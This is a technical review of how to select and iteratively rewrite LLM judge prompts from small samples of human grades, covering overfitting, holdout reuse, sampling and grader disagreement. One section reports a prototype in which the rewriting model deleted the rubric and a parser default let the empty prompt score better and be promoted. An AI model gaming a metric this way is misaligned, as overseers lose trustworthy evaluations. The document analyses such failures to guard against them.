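Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested a system that keeps rewriting a judge's prompt while the judge is in use. The judge graded shopping chatbots' replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as bias and toxicity. It ran on GPT-5.4-nano or Gemma 4, both small models for late 2026, and the stronger GPT-5.4 rewrote its prompt. In each run, 500 human-graded replies arrived one at a time, and the system rewrote the prompt after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 of them.

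The system can use several rewriting methods. A simple one, Rubric Synthesis, changes only the rubric, which is the part of the prompt that explains how to score:

1. GPT-5.4 reads the current rubric and up to 21 or 32 graded replies, depending on the settings.
2. It writes 12 rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one.
3. The judge grades the same 5, 16 or 32 replies with each new rubric and with the current one.
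4. The system keeps the rubric that scores best against the human grades.

At the first rewrite, the system has to choose a rubric using the same 20 replies that GPT-5.4 read to write it. At later rewrites, GPT-5.4 reads the replies graded since the last rewrite, and the system chooses using the replies GPT-5.4 read at the previous rewrite. This is a fair test for the six rubrics written from scratch, but it favors the current rubric and its revisions because GPT-5.4 may have written the current rubric from those same replies. Choosing the best of 13 rubrics on as few as five replies also introduces the same selection bias as choosing from a fixed pool.

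Rewriting often helped on replies that the loop had not yet seen. In one test with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and 16 replies used to choose among rubrics, the average error after the fourth rewrite was 0.36 points, about 55% lower than with the original prompt. The researchers then abruptly changed the mix of high and low grades, and the error rose to 1.10, well above the original prompt's. It rose further to 1.33 after the fifth rewrite and fell to 0.44 only after the sixth. These are medians of three runs. The way the system chose rubrics probably contributed to the high error after the change. The change came after reply 214, but at the fifth rewrite the system was still choosing rubrics based on replies 96 to 163.

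Kleinkop and colleagues also tested GEPA, a more elaborate optimizer in the DSPy library. GEPA keeps several prompts at once, including some that do well on only part of the cases, and has a model read records of how they performed and then revise them. No method was best for both judge models.

### Why rewriting can overfit faster than choosing

The most direct risk is that graded cases leak into the prompt. In the medical example, the lenient prompt for personal data passes three summaries that the person graded bad. Suppose one of them mentions that the patient teaches at a school. A model rewriting the prompt to fix this mistake might add the rule "Fail any summary that mentions a school." The observed agreement would rise from 13 to 14 out of 16, but the rule would hardly affect other summaries. Two more rules of this kind would give a perfect score and barely change the true agreement.

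A fixed pool written without the grades can contain such rules only by luck. *TextReg* (2026) describes the same pattern in prompt optimization generally, where overfitted prompts often grow longer and collect narrow instructions that suit particular examples. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) checked optimized prompts for eight-word sequences copied from the examples. This check catches copied text but would miss the rule about schools.

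The other risk is that each version depends on earlier scores. Suppose a model writes ten versions one after another and sees only the score of each. With $n$ pass-or-fail grades, a score has $n+1$ possible values, and each could lead the model to write a different next version. There are then $(n+1)^9$ possible tenth versions. The union bound has to count them all. For a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, the bound gives:

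| What the model learns after each version | Possible versions | Grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all ten already exist | 10 | 300 |
| Whether it beat the best so far | 1,023 | 531 |
| Its exact score | about $(n+1)^9$ | about 3,900 |

If the model also reads the graded outputs, counting versions this way gives no useful limit, leaving only the loose PAC-Bayes bounds.

These are worst cases, and the actual effect of seeing scores can be much smaller. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only scores. To apply it to evaluators, an attacker creates $k$ of them that return random verdicts, drops those that match fewer than half of the grades, and lets the rest vote on each output. The vote's true agreement is 50%, but its score on the graded sample exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. The best single evaluator's excess over 50% grows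 only with about $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

With 16 grades and 20 random evaluators, the vote would match 72% of the grades on average, and the best single evaluator 73%. With 100 evaluators, the vote would match 90% and the best single one 80%. So in a search of 20 versions, deliberately attacking through the scores gains nothing over picking the luckiest candidate. For a team with a short search, the bigger danger is that graded cases leak into the prompt.

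Rewriting can still produce real gains. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 points on test examples, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. In *SPLICE* (2026), repeated rewriting of a judge's rubric did better than picking the best of several independent attempts.

Smaller samples have produced worse results. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts GEPA tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the prompt it started from. The paper attributes this to overfitting, though a drop that large could also mean that a rewrite broke the answer format. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two optimized versions of a claim-checking system each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 10 examples on a held-out set of 120. All of these papers except *SPLICE* concern prompts for other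 tasks, so they show what such searches can do but not how often they do it with judges.

### A judge that matched 80% of one set and 52% of another

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report from September 2026, describes several months of running prompt-rewriting loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality, with models from one 2026 frontier family. One judge scored the quality of code directories from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 of the 54 directories, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of those 15 and on 51.9% of the full set. Wahi concludes that the tuning overfitted the subset.

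That is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. A match on 12 of 15 has a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 96%, so it barely rules out the lower figure. The size of the subset is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere describes it as 10 cases. A match on 8 of 10 would have an interval of 44% to 97%.

The 15 directories are among the 54, so a better comparison is with the other 39. If the prompt matched 12 of the 15, it matched 16 of the 39, or 41%. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so a lucky choice of subset is unlikely to explain it.

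But senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a model scored the other 39. The model was tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. If it gave whole-number scores, that could mean 30% of its scores were off by one. A judge that matched the engineers 80% of the time would then match the model less than 60% of the time, even without overfitting. The change of grader could explain about half of the gap. Wahi describes where the labels came from and lists this as a limitation.

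The 51.9% is the best result from six prompt versions that Wahi scored on the same 54 directories, so it is not a clean held-out score either. The six versions matched the grades on 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 directories. Versions two to five changed the content of the prompt, for example with stricter definitions or limits on the score for code that leaks memory. The sixth only made the judge write its explanation before its score. Wahi infers that rewriting a rubric eventually stops improving results, while constraining the structure of the output works.

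With 54 directories, these differences are too small to support that conclusion. The best version was right on 28 and the first on 25. In the most favorable case, the best version was right on every directory the first got right plus three more, which gives $p$ = 0.25 in a paired test. Any other split gives a higher value. Even the jump from the fifth version to the sixth gives $p$ = 0.06 at best. Explaining before scoring may well help, but Salinas and colleagues found the opposite with older models, and this test can't settle whether it does.

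### A deleted rubric that scored better

The same report describes another failure, unrelated to sample size. In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". The judge then returned loose text without any of the required fields. The parser, the code that reads scores from the judge's text, caught the errors and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The human scores were mostly closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software promoted the empty prompt. A person noticed the problem only when auditing the result.

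A held-out set would probably not have caught this, because a constant 3 would also be close to the human scores on new directories. The improvement in average error was therefore real, and the problem lay in the choice of metric and in the parser. A rank correlation would have exposed it, since rank correlation is undefined for constant scores. A simpler remedy is to count every unreadable answer as a failure of the judge. Adaptive search makes such bugs more dangerous because it tries many strange prompts and keeps whichever score best.

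Wrong grades cause a similar problem. In one of Wahi's contract-review tasks, a bug had flipped some human decisions, so an agreement without the required tax clauses was labeled "compliant". The loop, which was tuning the reviewing agent rather than a judge, counted the agent's correct objection as a mistake and removed the tax rules from the prompt. With a fixed pool, one wrong grade can lead to a worse candidate being chosen, but it can't remove correct rules from the candidates themselves.

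### What ten test outputs can establish

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, August 2026) tested its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on answers that were not used for tuning, but there were only 10 of them. Five experts graded 30 answers from an AI assistant for chemists at AstraZeneca. They graded four qualities, such as completeness, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the majority vote served as the human grade. Tuning used 20 of the graded answers, and alignment on the other 10 rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

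The study didn't involve any prompt rewriting. Its optimizer, LabeledFewShot from DSPy, only inserts graded examples into the prompt, and the final prompt contained eight. The study had no loop that could adapt to earlier scores. The test answers stayed out of the prompt, so the gain doesn't come from copying them.

Alignment here is one minus the average difference between the judge's grades and the experts'. Ten answers with four grades each give 40 comparisons, and the gain is a net improvement of five half-point steps. A single answer that improved by one step on all four qualities would account for four of those steps. If five different answers each improved by one step and none got worse, a paired test on the answers would give $p$ = 0.06. If the gain came from only two or three answers, the evidence would be even weaker.

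The researchers probably calculated the 0.80 baseline for the ten test answers differently from the result for all 30 answers. Over all 30, the untuned judge's majority verdict from three runs differed from the experts' on 16 of 120 grades, always by one step, which corresponds to an alignment of about 0.93. The ten test answers could score 0.80 on the same basis only if all 16 disagreements fell among them. The researchers had also picked Gemini 3.1 Pro from four models by its agreement on all 30 answers, including the ten they later tested on. This could raise both the 0.80 baseline and the final score of 0.86, so it matters less for the gain than for the final score.

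Ten outputs are enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy, such as when a new prompt takes the judge from nearly always right to wrong half the time, but too few to distinguish a gain of 0.06 from no gain. They also can't show how the judge handles failures that aren't in the sample. Even across all 30 answers, the experts' majority vote was never 0 for relevance or clarity. Adding examples was still a reasonable choice for Granqvist and colleagues, since it took little effort and the best estimate of its effect was positive.

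### Keeping the test grades honest

The simplest defence is to hold out a frozen set of human grades. When evaluators are rewritten in a loop, this also means not using scores on that set to decide when to stop or whether to restart the search, because each such decision makes the final score less trustworthy.

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) applied this scheme at Meta to a judge that compares an AI agent's code changes with reference versions. The labels came from software tests, not from people. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the judge's prompt for up to five rounds using 127 code changes. A second set of 85 was used to choose which version to keep, and a third set of 85 was used for the final test. On that test, the judge's agreement with the labels, corrected for chance, rose from 0.36 to 0.60 (measured by Scott's pi, which is similar to Cohen's kappa). Changing only the judge's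 pass mark gave 0.33, so the gain came from the new wording. A paired interval for the gain stayed above zero in each of three repeats.

Shahidi and colleagues also ran a much smaller test on another agent. The rewritten judge correctly predicted whether engineers had accepted a change in 13 of 17 cases, up from 10 for the old judge, and the 95% interval for the gain in Scott's pi ran from 0.00 to 0.74. On 16 older changes, the new judge was right 8 times and the old one 12 times. They attribute the lower score on older changes to changes in the agent, since they had tuned the old judge on the agent's earlier work.

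Wahi also froze a held-out set and gave the loop only the overall pass rate on it. On the largest task, performance rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, and Wahi thinks the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged prompt could shift the result by one case. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and Wahi treats their scores as warnings of possible problems.

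Nested cross-validation takes more computation here than with a fixed pool, because each repetition has to run the whole search again, including all the rewriting, without the left-out outputs. Reusing a finished prompt would not be a fair test, because those outputs were already in the model's input when it wrote the prompt.

The reusable holdout allows a team to consult the same held-out grades many times. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm for it called Thresholdout. The search can use the training grades freely, but it can reach the held-out ones only through these steps:

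1. Compute the evaluator's agreement on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a small threshold plus random noise, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out score with random noise added, and subtract one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

When an evaluator doesn't overfit, the search receives only confirmation that the evaluator's training score is about right, which reveals very little about the held-out grades. When an evaluator does overfit, the noise hides the details of those grades. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics that reveals almost nothing about any one person in the data.

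The method assumes that the held-out outputs are independent random draws from the kind the evaluator will be used to grade. For 20 evaluators, a margin of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula in the paper's main theorem requires about 1.1 million held-out grades. A tighter bound would require fewer, but the method would still fail in practice with tens of grades. Suppose an evaluator with a true agreement of 75% is scored on 16 training grades and 16 held-out ones. Even without overfitting, the two scores will differ by at least 6 points about 84% of the time. With a threshold of one point, which Dwork and colleagues mention as typical, chance differences would soon use up the budget.

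Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for public leaderboards in machine-learning contests, reveals less by publishing a new score only when an entry beats the best so far by more than a fixed step. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of that step. The search therefore can't use the small fluctuations that the random-voting attack exploits. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard showed a large false improvement and the Ladder only a small one.

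The Ladder guarantees that the published best score is accurate, not that the search finds a good evaluator. It allows any number of entries, but its guarantee is also weak for small samples. With 20 entries and a step of 10 points, its theorem requires about 4,200 grades to keep the published score within 20 points of the truth with 95% confidence.

A version of the Ladder without a fixed step is easier to use. It accepts a new entry only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. For pass-or-fail grades, this reduces to a simple rule. Let $b$ be the number of outputs on which only the new evaluator is right, and $c$ the number on which only the old one is. Accept the new one if

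$$(b-c)^2 > b+c$$

A new prompt that corrects two mistakes and adds none is accepted, because 4 is greater than 2. One that corrects three and adds one is rejected, because 4 is not greater than 4. Wahi's sixth version, with a net gain of three, would replace the first only if the two differed on fewer than nine directories. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, because it doesn't correct for repeated use or for entries that depend on earlier results. But it takes no extra work, and it stops a loop from adding a rule just to match one more grade.

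Neither method prevents overfitting to grades that the rewriting model can read. Showing the model its mistakes on 16 outputs reveals their grades, so applying the Ladder to the same 16 afterward doesn't help. The model has to learn from one set of grades and the Ladder has to use another, so 16 grades leave about eight for each.

### Do the reassuring results from contests apply?

Large contests provide the best evidence that reusing test data often does little harm. On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, entrants see their scores on a public test set and can keep improving their entries for months. The final ranking depends on a private set, and entrants don't see their scores on it until the contest ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 of these contests and found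 little sign of overfitting. Even among the best entries, the effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. This may be because entrants mostly use the public score to check whether they have clearly improved. Blum and Hardt point out that this is roughly what the Ladder would allow.

The contests had far more data than a team with a few human grades. Among the four accuracy contests with the most entries, the smallest public test set had 3,171 examples. If the false gain shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it does for a fixed pool, a false gain of one point with 3,171 examples would become about 14 points with 16. One contest had a public test set of only 90 examples, and its public and private scores differed substantially. This contest is the closest comparison for a team with tens of grades, though Roelofs and colleagues reasonably treat it as an outlier among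 contests.

Results for medium-sized samples fall in between. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to decide which settings to try next. For the larger datasets, they scored each setting on 500 validation examples. To isolate the effect of feedback, they measured how far the validation score exceeded the test score for all the settings tried at each step, not just the winners. This gap grew during Bayesian optimization on 41 of 48 classification datasets. On datasets with two classes, the settings it finally chose looked 3.3 points too accurate on average, including ordinary selection bias.

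Such gaps don't always lead to a worse choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) defines overtuning as a loss of true performance from continued tuning, and found none in about 60% of runs. Scoring each setting by repeated cross-validation instead of on a single validation set made overtuning much less common.

The comparison with contests also understates how easily rewriting loops can overfit. Kaggle entrants see a single score for thousands of examples and never learn which of their answers were wrong. A rewriting model usually reads each mistake together with the human grade, so it can write a rule for that one case in a single step. But a strong model may recognize the general principle behind a mistake and write a rule that also works on new outputs. Which happens depends on the model and the task, and it can't be determined from a score on the grades the model has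 read.

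## What the graded sample must be like for selection to work

The calculations so far treat the human grades as correct answers for a random sample of outputs. That takes four things for granted:

- The graded outputs resemble the ones the evaluator will meet in use.
- Each grade measures the criterion that the evaluator is supposed to check.
- The grader applies the same standard from the first output to the last.
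- Every output has one right grade.

If one of these assumptions is false, collecting more grades of the same kind doesn't help. It only makes selection more consistently choose a candidate that fits the wrong outputs or the wrong standard. A held-out set won't reveal the problem if its grades have the same fault.

### Outputs like those to come

Teams usually want an evaluator so they can improve a system, but each improvement changes the outputs and may change which evaluator is best. Suppose that in the medical example, 20 of the 27 bad summaries reveal personal data and the other 7 lack one of the six keys. An evaluator catches 16 of the leaks and 1 of the summaries with a missing key, so its coverage is 63%. The team then rewrites the pipeline's prompt, and only 5 leaks remain. The evaluator catches 4 of them and still catches 1 of the 7 other failures. Its coverage is now 42%, although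 the evaluator hasn't changed, and a candidate that is better at checking the keys might now be the right choice.

Two tests of rewritten judges, described earlier, support the same conclusion. In Kleinkop and colleagues' test, the judge's error tripled after an abrupt change in the mix of grades. Shahidi and colleagues' new judge did better than the old one on recent code changes but worse on older ones.

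One practitioner in the EvalGen study asked whether keeping the evaluators up to date would mean repeating the entire process. Shankar and colleagues think users may have to grade again whenever the outputs change, for instance because a provider replaces the model. They suggest asking users to grade new outputs from the running system. Their study ended before anyone deployed an evaluator, so it can't show how quickly one goes out of date.

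A team can get an early warning without grades by running the old candidates on the new outputs. The lenient and strict prompts for personal data gave different verdicts on 5 of 16 summaries. If their verdicts now differ on half of the new summaries, the summaries have changed in a way that matters for the choice. An unchanged rate of disagreement is weaker evidence that the summaries have stayed the same, because both prompts may miss a new kind of failure.

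### Which outputs to grade

Random sampling is the natural default because the formulas for selection bias and regret assume it, but a small random sample may contain few bad outputs. EvalGen therefore estimates which outputs are likely to be bad before any are graded. It gives each output a suspicion score, which is the sum of the pass rates of the candidate assertions that the output fails. Failing an assertion that passes 95% of outputs adds 0.95, while failing one that passes only 10% adds 0.1. EvalGen then alternates between the output with the highest score and the one with the lowest to try to collect a balanced mix of good and bad outputs for grading.

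Shankar and colleagues describe this method in words, but their printed formula adds up the pass rates of the assertions that an output passes. The two sums add up to the same total for every output, so the printed formula reverses the ranking. Because the method alternates between the highest and lowest outputs, it selects practically the same ones either way.

Shankar and colleagues compared four ways of picking 16 outputs to grade: at random, highest scores first, lowest scores first, and alternating between the two. They ran ten trials of each on the medical summaries and the product descriptions, with the same candidates every time, and measured the alignment of the chosen assertions on all the outputs. Random sampling gave widely varying results. The other three policies did better, but alternating was not consistently the best.

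This is weaker evidence against random sampling than it seems. The other policies involve no chance, so all ten trials of each used the same 16 outputs and gave the same result. Each policy therefore contributes only one result per task, and its lack of spread shows only that it is repeatable. It is also odd that picking the most suspicious outputs and picking the least suspicious ones should both help. The test does show that when 16 randomly chosen outputs are graded, the quality of the chosen assertions depends heavily on which outputs are drawn.

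*Metric Match* uses other language models to find a representative sample. Suppose a team wants to know how well a judge's scores correlate with human grades, and can afford 20 grades:

1. Several other models score all the outputs, and software computes the judge's average correlation with them.
2. The software draws 20 random samples of 20 outputs each and computes the same average on each sample.
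3. It keeps the sample whose average is closest to the one for all outputs.
4. People grade that sample, and the judge's correlation with their grades is the estimate.

The method assumes that if the judge's agreement with other models is typical on a sample, its agreement with people is typical there too. The study tested this on 15 sets of human ratings, with 300 outputs each and 5 to 50 grades per estimate. The judge was GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, and each time the other four supplied the comparison scores. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random samples, and the method needed 32.5% fewer grades to reach the same accuracy.

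These savings are averages over many repetitions, but a team draws only one sample. In single trials, the method beat a random sample 53.8% of the time. With five grades, the figure was between 57% and 64%, depending on the type of correlation, and with 50 grades it was about half. The benefit probably comes largely from avoiding very unrepresentative samples. It is worth having when the extra model calls are cheap, but it won't make an estimate from 20 grades reliable.

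*Metric Match* picks a sample to suit one judge. To choose among 20 candidates, a team would need a sample that is typical for all of them at once, which the study didn't test. Select-LLM, described earlier, is designed for choosing among candidates. It favors queries on which the likely winners disagree. Durmazkeser and colleagues derive this rule as an approximation to picking the query expected to reveal the most about which candidate is best. For each dataset, they tested it against five alternatives, including random sampling, on 1,000 random pools of 200 to 1,000 queries. The largest saving in annotations was 85% for finding a model close to the best, and slightly lower for finding the best one.

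Those tests used fixed reference answers. Human grades are less dependable, and the outputs on which the candidates disagree may well be the borderline ones on which people hesitate. A wrong grade on one of these outputs does more damage than elsewhere. With pass-or-fail verdicts, each grade divides the weight of every candidate that disagrees with it by $e^{1/T}$, relative to those that agree. If $T$ is 0.5, one mistaken grade makes the candidates that were right look about seven times less likely to be the best. A larger $T$ reduces the damage but also slows learning from correct grades. Durmazkeser and colleagues set $T$ without human annotations by using a candidate's similarity to the other candidates as a rough measure of its quality. That could mislead a team whose candidates are mostly near copies with the same fault.

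### Correcting for a skewed sample

A sample with extra bad outputs gives more information about coverage, but it can also change which candidate appears best. When about a third of the summaries are bad, the lenient prompt is more accurate than the strict one (81% to 75%). If a sampler picks eight bad summaries and eight good ones, the expected accuracies become 70% for the lenient prompt and 76% for the strict one. The strict prompt now wins because it catches twice as many of the bad summaries, which make up half of this sample.

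Reweighting undoes this by letting each graded output stand for all the similar ones that nobody graded. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the sampler picks output $i$, the corrected agreement is

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[f_k(x_i) = y_i\right]/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

For example, a team could sort the 84 summaries by suspicion score, draw 8 at random from the 28 most suspicious, and draw 8 more from the other 56. Each grade from the suspicious group then represents 3.5 summaries, and each of the others represents 7. The unequal weights make the result somewhat noisier. By a standard approximation, the 16 weighted grades are about as precise as 14 equally weighted ones, which is an acceptable loss if the sample contains more failures.

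Coverage and the false failure rate don't depend on how common bad outputs are, but they still need correction unless the sampler chose at random among the bad outputs and among the good ones. A sampler that favors outputs with many failed assertions finds the bad outputs that are easiest to catch, which makes coverage look too high.

Reweighting works only if every output had some chance of being selected for grading. EvalGen's alternating rule gives outputs in the middle of the ranking no chance, so no weights can make up for their absence. Select-LLM has the same limitation. A team that wants both a good choice of evaluator and an unbiased score can add randomness to the sampler, as in the example above, or draw a separate random sample for the score.

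### What a thumbs-down means

Even a representative sample may not measure the right thing, because EvalGen collects one verdict per output and applies it to every criterion. A thumbs-up is informative because EvalGen takes it to mean that the output meets all the criteria. With three criteria, 11 good summaries provide 33 passes. A thumbs-down means only that the summary failed at least one of the three, which leaves seven possible combinations of failed criteria.

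The grades are therefore much better for detecting false failures than for measuring coverage. An assertion that fails a summary the person liked is wrong, but one that passes a summary the person disliked may be right, because the summary may have failed on something else. The coverage score still counts that pass as a miss, which is how a wrong word limit could beat a correct one in the earlier example.

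Grading the 16 summaries on each criterion separately would take 48 verdicts instead of 16. Asking for a reason only when the grade is bad would add about five answers to the original 16. EvalGen asks for such a reason on the screen for people who grade before choosing criteria, and the two practitioners who used it liked being asked. However, five bad summaries divided among three criteria leave only one or two for each, so the scores measure the right thing but barely distinguish the candidates.

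Human grades are a poor standard for some criteria. Five of the nine practitioners doubted their own grades on criteria that software could check better, such as word count. Few people can tell at a glance whether a text has 145 words or 155, and if functions are selected by how well they match such guesses, a correct function may lose to one that makes the same mistakes as the grader. Three of the practitioners preferred to read the Python functions and choose for themselves, and one of them said this was practical for up to about ten lines of code. For word limits and formats, reading the code or running it on a few texts with known answers is more reliable than selection by grades, which leaves the human grades for criteria that need human judgement.

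### Standards that change during grading

The EvalGen user study is the best-known account of how people's standards shift. Nine practitioners each had up to 40 minutes with the tool and 100 tweets, from which GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted well-known people and organizations. Some stopped after ten grades, while others graded for up to ten minutes.

Five of the nine showed the criteria drift described earlier. For instance, two of them first rejected any output with an entry that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often such entries appeared, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

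When a grader's standard drifts, the grades follow two standards. Suppose someone grades 16 outputs, requiring all entries to be proper nouns for the first eight and only most entries for the rest. Two outputs in each half contain a single entry that is not a proper noun, so the person rejects the two in the first half and accepts the two in the second. One candidate evaluator applies the strict rule, another applies the relaxed rule, and both agree with the person on the other 12 outputs. Each matches 14 of the 16 grades, so they tie even though only the second applies the current standard. If the person regrades the first eight outputs under the relaxed rule, the strict candidate matches 12 grades and the relaxed one matches all 16.

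People don't always make such corrections. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. Grades given this way are consistent but no longer reflect what the person wants. Several participants did go back and change earlier grades, which Shankar and colleagues compare to teachers revising a marking scheme when they see common mistakes and then regrading the earlier papers.

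The same applies to a held-out set. If someone grades the selection sample first and the held-out outputs a day later, the chosen evaluator may score worse on the second set only because the grader's standard has changed, which would look like overfitting. Mixing the two sets during grading prevents this, and regrading a few early outputs at the end shows how much the standard has changed.

Drift might also fade with practice. One participant thought the tool should make everyone review at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapted theirs to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. Their study is too limited to show whether criteria settle, because the sessions were short and all but one of the participants worked on the researchers' task, in which they had no personal stake. People who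 know their own product well may start with firmer standards. Even if their standards do settle, the first grades in a sample remain the least trustworthy.

### Outputs with more than one reasonable grade

A careful, consistent grader can still find two grades equally defensible. For example, "She reports chest pain" may or may not count as revealing the patient's gender. If the form offers only two grades, the grader has to pick one, and the record doesn't show the doubt.

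Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this forced choice with response sets, in which people mark every grade they consider reasonable. For one output, let $\theta$ list the shares of people who would accept only a pass, only a fail, or both. The shares of passes and fails that a team records under forced choice are then

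$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

where the matrix $E$ describes careless errors and $F$ describes how people choose when both grades seem reasonable to them.

Suppose nobody makes careless errors, and 30% of people would accept only a pass, 10% only a fail, and 60% either. If those who accept either choose a pass 80% of the time, the team records 78% passes (30% + 48%). If they choose a pass 20% of the time, it records 42% (30% + 12%). The majority grade changes from pass to fail even though everyone's opinion of the output is the same.

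This can lead a team to select the wrong judge. In the first case, 70% of people consider a fail reasonable. A team that handles medical data might want to block every summary that at least half of its graders could reasonably fail, including this one. But most of the recorded grades are passes, so a judge that lets the summary through gets credit for agreeing with them.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect with five commercial language models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The usual method, which measures agreement with a single combined label per item, selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one they selected by taking response sets into account. The size of the loss probably depends on the subject, since toxicity has many more borderline cases than the presence of six keys. Their model also assumes that all graders make careless errors at the same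 rate and resolve doubts in the same way, which is unlikely when their backgrounds differ.

The simplest remedy is a third button for outputs that could reasonably get either grade. If graders always use it for those outputs, their answers contain as much information as response sets, and nobody has to read anything twice. The team can then choose an evaluator using the clear cases and decide on a rule for the rest.

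### When experts read the rules differently

A third button helps when one person is undecided, but not when graders disagree and each is sure. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found such a case in the Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. All had the question, a model answer and the official grading rules.

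On 12 of the answers, the examiners agreed with one another about as well as three leading models did. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of graders, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The other three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The rules give 0 or 1 point to a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 to one with good reasoning, but they don't state how to treat a missing citation. These are the scores, with each grader's average distance from the mean of the three examiners:

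| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average of 5 or more, close to the grades from examiners B and C. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano was close to examiner A, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5.

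Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that choosing a judge by its agreement with the panel's average filters out the minority reading. The table supports this, since a judge that graded exactly like examiner A would be 3.7 points off on these answers. But averaging doesn't simply favor the majority reading either. No examiner gave the mean grades of 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8, and the three models do well because their grades fall between the examiners' grades. A judge that gave every contested answer a 5 would come even closer to the means, though its grades would reflect neither reading of the rules.

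Choosing by examiner A's grades alone would not have solved the problem in this pool. Kimi K2.6 had the highest correlation with examiner A over all 15 answers (0.75) because it agreed on the uncontested ones, but it gave the contested answers an average of 5.2, compared with examiner A's 1.3. A sampler that picks answers on which the candidates disagree might also have missed the contested answers, since most of the models agreed with each other about them.

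The study is too small to show how often this happens. All three contested answers responded to the same question, and the same examiner gave every minority grade, so it is hard to tell whether the disagreement reflects a coherent alternative reading or one person's severity. The examiners also did not discuss beforehand how to apply the rules. The researchers omitted this discussion on purpose to preserve differences of interpretation, but most teams could hold one.

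All 26 models also had the same prompt. A prompt stating that a missing decisive citation makes the reasoning unusable would probably move many of them toward examiner A. A team that generates grader prompts can write candidates for each reading, compare them with each grader separately, and decide which reading it wants. If it averages the human grades first, it chooses a reading without noticing.

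### Testing a judge against several graders

When people disagree, it makes little sense to demand that a judge match all of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a more realistic standard, which is whether the judge represents the group about as well as one of its members does. The test requires at least three people who grade the same random sample of outputs:

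1. Leave out one person. For each output, compare how well the judge and that person match the grades of the others.
2. Compute the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin $\varepsilon$.
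4. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Accept the judge if it passes against at least half of the people.

The margin reflects how much cheaper a judge is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. With three graders, it must pass against at least two.

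They recommend 50 to 100 outputs and set 30 as the minimum for the standard version of the test. EvalGen's 16 would usually be too few. For example, a judge might be exactly as good as each person, doing better on 15% of the outputs, worse on 15%, and tying on the rest. With a margin of 0.2 and 16 outputs, a typical sample gives $p$ = 0.08, so the judge fails. With 50 outputs, $p$ is below 0.01, so it passes even after the correction. But three people who each grade 50 outputs produce 150 grades, over nine times as many as in the medical example.

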